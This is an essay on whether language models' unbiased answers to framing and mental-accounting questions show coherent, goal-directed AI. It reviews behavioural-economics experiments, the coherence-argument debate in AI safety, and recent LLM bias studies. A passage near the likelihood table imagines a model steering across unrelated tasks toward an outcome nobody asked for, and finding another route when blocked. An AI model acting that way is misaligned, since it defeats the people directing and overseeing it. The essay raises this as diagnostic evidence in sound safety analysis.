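# Whether bias-free answers on economic-choice tests show coherent goal-directedness in AI

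## Framing, mental accounting and the argument from capability to coherence

Framing effects and mental accounting are two ways people regularly depart from the classical theory of rational choice. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently, for example as gains or as losses. Mental accounting means treating money differently according to its label, source or purpose. Psychologists and economists have documented both since the 1970s, largely by asking people short hypothetical questions and comparing the answers.

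Researchers now put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some recent models answer without the errors people make. These results are relevant to an older prediction that as AI systems grow more capable, they will act as if every choice served one consistent ranking of outcomes, and will pursue goals accordingly. The strength of this evidence depends on both the models and the questions, which psychologists wrote for people and for a different purpose.

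### One disease, two descriptions

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman posed the best-known framing question. They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent of the students chose A and 28 percent chose B.

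Another 155 students read the same story with different options. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 22 percent chose the certain outcome and 78 percent chose the gamble.

If 200 of the 600 people live, then 400 die, so C is the same as A, and D is the same as B. The average number of survivors is 200 under all four. Both groups faced the same disease and programmes, but the share choosing the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower in the group offered C and D.

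Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university teachers and physicians. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, reported that it also occurs when the same person answers both versions within a few minutes. People who see their conflicting answers are typically puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they still want the safe option when the question is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about lives lost, but they also want to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was more like an optical illusion than an arithmetic error.

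Expertise does not protect people much from framing effects either. Two years later, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman discussed an earlier experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some respondents read survival figures: of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 radiation patients live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures stated as deaths. In the first group 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second, presumably because cutting the immediate risk of death from 10 percent to zero seems like a bigger improvement than raising immediate survival from 90 percent to 100. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students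 than among clinic patients.

One complaint about the disease problem is that it describes one option more fully than the other. "200 people will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400, while the description of the risky programme gives both possible outcomes, so a careful reader might take the first option to mean "at least 200". DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, corrected this imbalance and still found the framing effect.

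These respondents break the rule of description invariance, which requires the same choice under every equivalent description of the options. In Kahneman and Tversky's practical test, if people would recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when seeing them together, they should give the same answer when seeing them separately. Framing tests come in pairs because a single answer cannot break the rule. Choosing both A and D breaks it, but neither choice does on its own.

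### Expected utility, and a pair of gambles

The theory that framing effects offend against is expected utility theory. It tells a chooser to do the following. Give every possible outcome a number, its utility, which stands for how much the chooser values it. For each option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Then take the option with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an option with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

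p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

An expected-utility maximiser is a chooser whose preferences all fit this pattern for some fixed utility function u. The chooser does not need to calculate expected utilities.

Interpreting any test of this kind requires distinguishing utility from money. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a choice between an 85 percent chance of $1,000 and a sure $800. The gamble pays $850 on average, but most people take the $800. This is consistent with expected utility theory if the first few hundred dollars are worth more to them than the next few hundred, an idea that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. A chooser who always takes the highest average payoff is indifferent to risk, which is only one of many ways to maximise expected utility.

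Two questions in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk, show where framing conflicts with expected utility. In both, the respondent first receives some money and then has to choose.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Money received at the start | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Safe option | gain 500 for certain | lose 500 for certain |
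| Risky option | even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing | even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing |
| Final result of the safe option | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Final result of the risky option | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely |

Most people took the safe option in the first version and the risky one in the second. But the last two rows are the same in both columns, because both versions offer a choice between a sure 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, on top of whatever the respondent already owned.

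Now try to find a utility function that fits. Taking the safe option in the first version requires

u(1,500) > ½·u(1,000) + ½·u(2,000).

Taking the risky option in the second requires

u(1,500) < ½·u(1,000) + ½·u(2,000).

No function satisfies both, however cautious or reckless the person may be. The theory allows someone to take the safe option both times or gamble both times, but not to switch, unless they are exactly indifferent between the two. Indifference would not make a whole group favor one option and then the other.

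Prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people judge changes from a reference point, here the sum just received, rather than final amounts. Each further unit of change counts for less than the one before. A gain of 500 therefore has more than half the appeal of a gain of 1,000, so people prefer the sure gain. A loss of 500 also hurts more than half as much as a loss of 1,000, so people prefer to gamble when they face losses. Raising the opening gift from 1,000 to 2,000 moves the reference point, which makes the same final amounts look like losses instead of gains and reverses the choice.

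Kahneman and Tversky could think of only two ways for a chooser to be sure of avoiding this. One is to translate every problem into a standard form before judging it, for instance by restating gains and losses as total wealth, as business schools tell their students to do. The other is to judge options only by their average results, and anyone who does this will pass every test of this sort. They thought neither came naturally to people.

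### The lost ticket and the lost banknote

Economists call money fungible, meaning that one dollar is worth the same as any other, whatever account its owner has assigned it to. People often don't treat it that way. *How Mental Accounting Shapes Our Financial Choices*, a 2026 primer by Andrea Caceres-Santamaria for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares $20 received as a birthday present with $20 earned at a part-time job. The birthday money tends to be easier to spend. Many people also treat tax refunds as a bonus, although the money was already theirs.

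The standard test question is again one of Tversky and Kahneman's from 1981. They asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a play with a $10 admission price and discovering that they had lost a $10 bill. 88 percent said they would still buy a ticket. Another 200 people imagined that they had already bought the $10 ticket but had lost it and could not recover it. Only 46 percent said they would buy another.

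In both stories the theatregoer is $10 worse off at the door and can see the play for $10 more. If money is fungible, the two cases call for the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people treat the cases differently because they keep something like a ledger. They charge the lost ticket to the account for the play, so a second ticket brings the cost to $20, which many find too much. They don't charge the lost banknote to any particular account, so losing it just makes them feel slightly poorer.

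In a companion question, 68 percent said they would make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29 percent would make the same trip to save $5 on a $125 calculator.

Some of these results have held up better than others. A 2025 replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, found a smaller theatre effect, with 90 percent willing to buy a ticket after losing the cash and 77 percent after losing the ticket. The calculator effect nearly disappeared. 11 percent would make the trip for the cheap calculator and 7 percent for the expensive one, and that difference could easily be chance. Participants were still more cautious over gains (84 percent) than over losses (56 percent). So the human pattern that a model might share is real, but its size depends on the question and on who is answering.

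Mental accounting also affects how people spend their own money. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, a study of actual petrol purchases, drivers switched to lower-octane fuel when prices rose, and did so more than the loss of income could explain. They behaved as though "gas money" were a separate fund.

Kahneman and Tversky conceded in 1984 that the two versions of the theatre problem may differ in substance as well as in wording, because paying twice for the same ticket may be more annoying than losing a banknote. If that annoyance counts as part of the outcome, a person who would buy a ticket after losing cash but not after losing a ticket is not being inconsistent. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people who answered the lost-cash version first were more willing to replace a lost ticket, but answering the lost-ticket version first did not make people less willing to buy one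 after losing cash. This suggests that many people regarded their refusal to buy as a mistake once they compared the two cases. I still think a split answer on the disease problem is a much clearer case of inconsistency, because that problem has no such difference in substance between its versions.

### What inconsistency can cost

The usual argument that inconsistent preferences are harmful, even though they look harmless on a questionnaire, is the money pump. This is a series of trades, each welcomed by the victim, that leaves the victim with the original item and less money. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an AI Impacts page written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, gives an example with fruit. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Starting with an apple, this person will pay a cent to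 swap it for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. The person then has an apple again but three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

The same trick works on anyone who switches in the 1979 pair. A customer holds an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The trader describes this as 1,000 in hand plus a coin toss for another 1,000, and offers to replace the toss with a sure 500 for a fee of 1. The customer is cautious about gains and pays. The trader then describes the resulting 1,500 as 2,000 in hand less a sure loss of 500, and offers to replace the loss with a coin toss between losing 1,000 and losing nothing, again for a fee of 1. The customer prefers a gamble to a sure loss and pays again. The customer now holds the original gamble and has lost 2 in fees.

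This can cost people money even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined options, all of them picked the better one. In a version with much smaller stakes, which some participants played for real money, 60 percent still chose the worse combination.

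### From costly mistakes to coherent machines

The coherence argument, in its simplest form, is a prediction based on these losses. An agent whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory can lose things it values and get nothing in return. A capable agent will tend to notice such losses and stop them, or its makers will. Capable agents will therefore come to act as expected-utility maximisers. AI Impacts claims only that there is some pressure in this direction, of unknown strength, and theorists dispute how much anyone could infer about behaviour from the conclusion.

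Economists used similar reasoning about people long before anyone applied it to AI. In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman listed the usual reasons for expecting human choice to be rational: people generally pursue their goals effectively, especially when they have incentives and can learn from experience; competition favours the rational; and the rules of rational choice are so appealing that we should expect people to follow them. The first two apply to AI almost unchanged, since training gives a system feedback on its mistakes and developers compete to sell the system that makes the fewest. Tversky and Kahneman thought these reasons failed for people, largely because framing effects and other departures from the theory were too common and too systematic to be noise.

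This is what makes a model's unbiased answers look significant. If framing effects told against the argument in the human case, their absence in a machine might seem to tell in its favour. Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

1. Capable language models answer framing and mental-accounting questions without the errors that people make.
2. In people, those errors were evidence against coherence, that is, against describing their choices as expected-utility maximisation.
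3. Capable models lack the errors, so capability brings coherence.
4. Capable AI will therefore pursue goals coherently.

Step 1 is a claim about answers, so tests that pose questions bear on it directly. An experimenter gives a model the two versions of a problem separately, usually many times, and compares its choices. For instance, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 such tests for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* and found each of 30 biases in at least some of 20 models. These tests measure answer-level consistency, meaning agreement among the choices a model states when questioned.

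Step 2 rests on evidence from humans and a point of logic. A person whose choice changes between equivalent descriptions of the same options violates expected utility theory. How much we can infer about a person or a machine from consistent choices is a separate question, for theory rather than experiment.

Step 3 requires comparisons between weaker and stronger models, and evidence about why the stronger ones do better. The disease problem was published in 1981, and commentators have explained the right answer many times. A model could answer consistently because it works out that the options are equivalent, because its training text contained the problem and its solution, or because it imitates how a careful person would reply. Experiments with unfamiliar versions or altered numbers can help distinguish these explanations.

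Step 4 moves from answers to conduct. Goal-directedness means choosing actions because they bring about some outcome, and adjusting them when circumstances change. The relevant evidence therefore comes from comparing what models say they would choose with what they do, and from observing them on long tasks. The goal may be one that a prompt or task assigns, such as fixing a fault in a program, or one of the model's own. Experiments can measure how competently a model pursues an assigned goal. A goal of its own would have to show up across many tasks, including tasks where nobody had asked for it.

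## What consistent choices can show in theory

Framing errors are evidence against describing someone as an expected-utility maximiser, but a model that avoids them is not necessarily one, and an expected-utility maximiser need not have goals. Biased choices do not show a lack of goals either, since many people who make framing errors pursue goals very effectively.

### Any behaviour maximises something

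Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the inference from maximising utility to having goals in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). People worried about advanced AI often reasoned that we could not expect to notice an exploitable inconsistency in an agent much cleverer than us, because the agent could notice it too and remove it. They concluded that such an agent would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, which they considered dangerous. Shah accepted that the agent would look this way, but argued that everything else also looks like an expected-utility maximiser.

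Take any system at all and write down what it would do in every situation, where a situation means the entire history of the world so far. Call the history h and the action a, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour scores more, so it maximises U perfectly. The same is true of a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. None of these pursues anything in the ordinary sense, and there is no particular way to exploit them. Shah adds that such a system could even be intelligent, if it contained an accurate model of the world that had no influence on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build one, but this is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from any theorem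 about utility.

Someone who already has probabilities and a ranking of outcomes can still use expected utility theory to combine them. The theory fails to rule out any behaviour only when an "outcome" can be a whole history of the universe, because any behaviour then fits some ranking. If outcomes are states of the world at one moment, the theory does rule out some behaviour, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system ranks such states.

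Framing tests avoid this problem by fixing in advance what counts as an outcome. Tversky and Kahneman counted only survivors. If the outcome also included the wording, as in "200 people live, and the question used the word 'saved'", then choosing both A (the sure option in the "saved" version) and D (the gamble in the "die" version) would fit some utility function. So unbiased answers show that a model's choices depend on the numbers and not the wording.

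The absence of a framing effect gives little information, though. In the disease problem as Tversky and Kahneman printed it, the certain programme comes first in both versions. A program that always prints the first option will answer A and C, so it will never show a framing effect. A program that chooses at random won't show one over many runs either, because it picks the certain programme half the time in both versions. An experimenter can catch these two programs by shuffling the options and repeating each question, but neither precaution would catch a program that reads the question properly and works out the right answer without having any goals.

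### Pressure against waste

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that Shah had shown what is logically possible, but that forecasting requires probabilities. Even if every behaviour could maximise something, some behaviours are more likely than others.

She also objects that a system doesn't become coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. Suppose an automated assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes she can't attend. Perhaps the assistant simply prefers agreeing to things, and its choices satisfy that preference. But if it acts on preferences for her to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs them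 differently at each step, it has wasted money by its own standards, whatever preference an observer could attribute to it.

According to Grace, waste like this can produce change if the system corrects itself, its makers correct it, or more coherent competitors do better. She guesses that corrections would leave the system close to where it started, but less wasteful. For example, a system that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would more likely settle on twelve than come to prefer some elaborate sequence of trades. Less waste generally means pursuing something more effectively, just as a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans would get further by keeping any one of them.

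Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and she cites the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles on which people persistently violate expected utility theory. The pressure also doesn't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences. In the discussion that followed, she and Shah largely agreed that the argument may show how a system goes from weakly having goals to strongly having them, but not that a clever system has any goals to begin with. Two weeks later, AI Impacts likewise limited the expected pressure to systems that start with some minimal goal-directedness. People disagree about whether language models meet that condition.

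Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, saw a more basic problem with Grace's defence of the argument, which relies on the agent's actual internal preferences. He objected that nobody can yet say what it means for a real system to have preferences of the kind the theory describes. Grace tried to define them in a footnote as tendencies to act in favour of certain outcomes, but a definition based on behaviour brings back Shah's problem.

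Utility may be a useful summary of a chooser without describing anything inside the chooser. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video-game character, who dies when the number reaches zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and a number like that might help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but it would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver.

This matters for tests on language models because researchers can collect as many answers as they like without learning what produces them. The same consistent answers could come from one stable set of preferences, from several sets that happen to agree on the questions asked, or from none. If Ngo is right, it is not yet clear what researchers should look for inside the network.

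### What the theorems require

Writers on AI risk often refer to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or else risk ending up with less of what it values for no gain. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and argued that none of them proves this.

The best-known candidate is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It establishes that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

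- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same chance of some third option into both X and Y does not change which the agent prefers.
- **Continuity.** If Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

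The theorem alone does not show that inconsistent choices expose an agent to losses or exploitation. Showing that requires money-pump arguments, which rest on further assumptions.

Thornley focused on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference between those two. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

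An agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid exploitation by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, an agent that holds the egg plus a dollar might swap it for the album, having no preference against doing so, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. An agent that follows the policy refuses the second swap and keeps the album. It has not acted against any preference or lost anything it values, yet its preferences still don't fit expected utility theory.

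Some defenders of the coherence argument replied that they use "coherence theorem" more broadly than Thornley does. Another commenter pointed out that an agent following his policy behaves roughly as if it had picked a utility function at random and then stuck to it, which for many purposes is coherent enough. Thornley's conclusion still holds, because he claims only that nobody has proved that advanced AI will have no gaps in its preferences.

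The questions in framing tests force a choice, so they cannot show whether a model that picks the album prefers it, is indifferent or has a preferential gap. To tell these apart, a tester would have to add a dollar to one option and ask again.

The tests also don't check transitivity. The theorem takes for granted that preferences don't depend on how options are described. Someone could give the same answers under every wording and still prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Passing a framing test therefore doesn't establish that a model's choices fit expected utility theory, let alone that the model has goals.

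### Two consistent answerers with no aims of their own

Suppose a user types each option's possible payoffs and their probabilities into a calculator program. The program multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds the results for each option, and prints the name of the option with the highest total. When two options tie, it prints the certain one.

In one pair of decisions, most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose a combination $10 worse than the alternative. A calculator that prints the option with the higher average, and the certain option in a tie, produces the better combination. In the first decision, a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000 averages $250, which beats a sure $240, so the calculator prints the gamble. In the second, a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 averages a loss of $750, the same as the sure loss, so it prints the sure loss. In the disease problem, all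 the programmes have the same average outcome, so it prints the certain one both times.

The program answers these questions more consistently than most physicians do, but it has no goals. If the user ignores the printout and takes the worse gamble, the program does nothing to change that choice. It can't answer the lost theatre ticket question until the user enters what the play is worth.

Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. The calculator is not such an agent, because its output raises nobody's payoff unless a person acts on it. Someone could connect it to a brokerage account and let it trade, which would make it an agent of a sort, with a goal its owner had assigned. People do the same with language models when they give them tools and instructions, so a system that answers well but has no goals may need little change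 to become one that pursues a goal. But its answers would have been just as consistent before that change.

A more realistic case is a capable conversational model with many users. A retired teacher tells it that she can't afford to lose her savings, and it recommends the safe investment whether her broker's letter describes the choice in terms of gains or losses. A young trader tells it that he wants the highest average return and doesn't mind losing everything, and it recommends the risky investment under both descriptions. It also helps a tenant argue for a lower rent, and then helps her landlord argue for a higher one.

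None of these conversations shows a framing effect, but taken together the model's answers do not serve any single ranking of investments or rents. On Grace's reasoning this looks like waste, since the model pushes the same rent down and then up again. Nobody in a position to correct the model has any reason to, though, because the tenant and the landlord both got the help they asked for and the developer got two satisfied customers. Whether waste gets corrected depends on what somebody counts as a loss, and developers mostly count failures to help the user who is asking.

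This model might have the single aim of helping whoever is talking to it, but the same description would fit the calculator. A system that aimed to help people would presumably do more than respond when asked. It might look for more people to help, or accept a worse result in one conversation to get better results in later ones. Questions that test for framing effects can't show whether the model would do either.

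### Biased people with firm goals

A person can make inconsistent choices and still pursue a goal for decades. Suppose a nurse has $2,000 of credit-card debt at 20 percent interest and $30,000 in a retirement fund that earns 3 percent. She could withdraw $2,000 without penalty, pay off the card, and be about $340 a year better off, but she won't because the fund is for retirement. This is a textbook failure to treat money as fungible. Yet she also pays into the fund every month for thirty years, takes extra shifts when she falls behind, and retires on it.

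The nurse is goal-directed by any ordinary standard, and her mental account may even help her succeed. If she took money from the fund for a good reason this year, she might do it for a worse one next year.

Economists have developed this idea at length. *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (Burgh, Melo and Shum, 2026) reviews work by Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler, who modelled a person as a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, with mental accounts as one of the planner's tools. *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting* (Blow and Crawford, 2026) summarises Simone Galperti's theory of consumers who give too much weight to the present and don't yet know which goods they will need most. Such consumers may do best by capping what they spend on particular goods, sometimes along with a rule about minimum savings. In Botond Kőszegi and Filip Matějka's theory, which doesn't involve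 temptation, a fixed budget for each category saves some of the attention needed to track every price.

Burgh and colleagues add another reason, which applies even to a perfectly patient person. Suppose a diner always spends exactly her monthly budget of $60 on restaurant meals. At $10 a meal she buys six, and at $20 she buys three. The restaurant takes in $60 either way, so it gains nothing by raising its price, since the model ignores the cost of producing the meals. Another diner wants six meals a month and will pay anything below $30 for each, so the restaurant can charge him nearly $30 and take in almost $180. The first diner's budget, which looks like a mistake about money, protects her from the restaurant's market power.

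The protection has a cost, because a fixed budget can't follow changes in what the diner wants. In their model there are two categories of goods. A unit from one of them will turn out to be worth v_H to her and a unit from the other v_L, but she doesn't know in advance which will be which. Write v̄ for the average of the two values and Δ for the distance of each from that average. If p is the price she faces with a budget and p_N the price she faces without one, budgeting is better whenever

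p_N / p > 1 + Δ / v̄.

With values of 12 and 8, v̄ is 10 and Δ is 2, so she should budget if flexibility would expose her to a markup above 20 percent. As competition among sellers increases, the markup shrinks and the reason to budget disappears.

The result is theoretical, and it depends on what the person would do without a budget. Someone who responds to a higher price by moving enough of her spending elsewhere has the same protection without one. Burgh and colleagues predict stricter budgets in markets with fewer sellers but do not test this against data.

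If mental accounting can serve a purpose, its absence is not always a sign of better judgement. If a model's advice to a nurse is to pay off her credit card from her retirement fund, it matches the textbook answer but may be bad for her. Mental accounts also solve problems that come with wanting things over a long period, such as temptation and sellers who take advantage. A system that wants nothing and buys nothing does not have these problems, so we would not expect it to keep mental accounts for itself.

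Economists face a version of Shah's difficulty when they try to tell whether someone keeps mental accounts. Blow and Crawford imagine an observer who sees only the prices a person faced and what the person bought, and ask when hidden accounts could explain the purchases. The answer depends heavily on how many accounts the observer allows. With a single account, the test is the standard one for rational consumers, which checks whether the purchases fit one stable ranking of everything on offer. Any purchases will pass if there are as many accounts as goods. The mental-accounts hypothesis is therefore a distinct, testable claim only when a few accounts with fixed contents have to explain all the purchases.

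An observer who can keep adding accounts can explain any choices, as can one who can write a utility function over whole histories. To avoid this, Blow and Crawford recommend choosing the grouping of goods that would have ruled out the most possible choices, among those that fit the observed ones. This takes a lot of searching, since 12 goods can be grouped in 4,213,597 ways.

They also distinguish two kinds of order that could look alike from outside. In one, each account is internally consistent, but nothing ensures that money is divided sensibly among the accounts. In the other, which economists call two-stage budgeting, that division must be part of the best overall plan. The model with many users resembles the first kind, with each conversation as a separate account. Finding out whether a model has anything like an overall plan requires comparing its choices across conversations, which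 a framing test does not do.

### How far an unbiased answer should move us

Consistent answers neither prove that an AI has goals nor rule it out. How much they should change anyone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of consistent answers if the AI has goals divided by their probability if it doesn't. If the ratio is 1, the answers are not evidence either way.

Take two hypotheses about a model that gives unbiased answers. Either it is a coherent agent with stable aims of its own, or it is a competent answerer with no goals. For illustration, suppose that a coherent agent would give unbiased answers with probability 0.9 and a competent answerer with probability 0.8, and that someone starts out 20 percent confident that the model is a coherent agent. The updated confidence is

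(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82,

or about 22 percent. The table compares this with two other observations. All the probabilities in it are invented.

| Observation | Probability from a coherent agent | Probability from a competent answerer without goals | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased answers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| Biased answers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11% |
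| Pursuit of the same unrequested outcome across unrelated tasks, at some cost | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 88% |

On these numbers, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. Asking more framing questions doesn't help much either, because the results aren't independent. A model that can answer consistently across one pair of equivalent descriptions can usually do so across the next. If ten results were independent, each with a ratio of 1.125, they would raise confidence from 20 to 45 percent. Showing that a model calculated its answers rather than remembered them would also do little to favour the coherent agent, since the calculator program calculates too.

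For mental-accounting questions, the likelihood ratio could even fall below 1, because some agents with long-term aims would have good reasons to keep mental accounts. If that lowers their probability of an unbiased answer from 0.9 to 0.7, the same 20 percent prior drops to 18 percent.

The last row of the table describes behaviour that would be strong evidence of goal-directedness. Suppose a model keeps steering towards the same result, which nobody asked for, while fixing software, planning a trip and summarising a contract. It accepts worse performance on the task to get there, and finds another route when someone blocks the first. The table gives only a 0.3 probability of seeing this in a coherent agent, but a system without goals would almost never do it.

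Grace's argument affects the starting figure in this calculation. If pressure against waste is strong and models begin with something like preferences, 20 percent may be too low. Someone persuaded by her argument should raise the figure before seeing any framing results, and still change it very little afterwards.

Unbiased answers could be better evidence of how well a model would pursue an assigned goal, because incompetent systems fail framing questions more often. If a model that would manage a budget well passes the test nine times in ten, and one that would manage it badly passes half the time, a good manager is 1.8 times as likely to pass. A pass would then raise a 20 percent prior probability that the model is a good manager to 31 percent. That increase is still modest, but the test is at least related to whether a model can look after money.

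### Coherence in the process

Defenders of the coherence argument have a good reply to much of this criticism. They argue that the need for coherence comes from tasks, whatever the minds that carry them out are like, so the critics are looking for coherence in the wrong place.

Building a piece of software over several weeks takes thousands of actions, and most of them have to fit what came before. A process that changed its purpose every few minutes would never finish. So any process that does finish will look much like an agent with the goal of building that software, and the resemblance grows as the task gets longer and more varied. But the trained network may be a collection of habits with no single aim. The whole run pursues the goal, which includes the network, its instructions, its notes, its tools and the checks that catch its mistakes. Similarly, a company can pay its suppliers on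 time for fifty years even if everyone in its accounts department is forgetful.

A model with many users has no single aim across all its conversations, but that seems less reassuring when one conversation can run for a long time. If a landlord's conversation runs for a month, and the model has a bank account and permission to send letters, then it acts in the world on the landlord's behalf for that month. Developers have a strong incentive to make such runs longer, because a model can do more valuable work in them.

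This is a serious argument for the last step of the inference from unbiased answers, which is expecting capable AI to pursue goals coherently. But it applies only to goals the AI is assigned. People disagree about whether training on long tasks would also give the network aims that persist across tasks. Some expect it to, because a model that practises month-long work needs habits of thinking far ahead, and because tendencies to plan ahead should win out over others. Others answer that training data and environment shape a network much more than its existing tendencies do, and that training may just reward completing each instruction and then stopping.

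If coherence belongs to the process, a framing question is a poor test of it, because answering one takes only a single step. A model could give the same answer to both versions of the disease problem and still lose track of its assignment on the second day. Another model could be swayed by the wording every time and still finish the job, if something in the process restated each choice in a standard form before anyone acted on it.

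## Experiments on gain and loss framing

Early large language models showed a framing effect much like the human one. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave versions of the disease problem to GPT-3, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT. When the gamble had less than an even chance of saving everyone, as in the original problem, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3 percent of the time if the options described people being saved and 60.0 percent if they described people dying. Tversky and Kahneman's students had chosen it 28 and 78 percent of the time, respectively.

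Jones and Steinhardt varied the number of people at risk and the odds, keeping the average number of survivors the same for both options. They also varied whether the gamble was labeled option A or option B and whether it came first or second, which made 704 prompts in all. The effect depended heavily on the odds.

| Chance that the gamble saves everyone | Gamble chosen, "saved" wording | Gamble chosen, "die" wording | Difference in points |
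|---|---|---|---|
| Below one half | 11.3% | 60.0% | 48.7 |
| One half | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25.0 |
| Above one half | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |

At good odds, GPT-3 gambled almost every time under either wording, which left little room for a difference. A small difference in a framing test can therefore mean that the wording has little influence, or that another factor, such as the odds, largely determined the choice.

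### Reasoning models and the highest average

The main evidence that some newer models no longer show the effect comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026). They compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles. The gambles resembled famous ones but were not identical, so that models would be less likely to recognise them.

| Option A | Average payoff of A | Option B | Average payoff of B |
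|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a loss version. Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation or for none, and put every question to each model ten times.

The researchers compared the answers with an expected-payoff benchmark, an idealised chooser that always takes the option with the highest average payoff. For each question, they calculated how often a model picked a given option, then correlated those rates with the benchmark's choices. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

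The best-known models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their correlations with the benchmark ranged from 0.86 to 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are conversational models, which answer without such extended working. Their correlations were below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people depart from the theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human answers, but its correlation with them was only 0.42, so the conversational models were not simply copying people.

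Conversational models also changed their answers a good deal when the two options swapped places, while reasoning models hardly did. Such changes are inconsistent because the order of the options doesn't affect their payoffs.

The reasoning models did best when the question gave them the odds. When Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, the models had to judge the odds for themselves, and all the leading models moved away from the benchmark and towards the human answers. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved further, and the conversational models moved a long way, as did most of the smaller reasoning models that anyone can download. People, by contrast, came closer to the benchmark when they saw past payoffs. Few decisions outside a laboratory come with exact probabilities, so the results from lists may be a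 better guide to how these models would choose in practice.

Most models came closer to the benchmark when they had to explain their choice in one sentence, but asking for a mathematical justification often moved them further away again.

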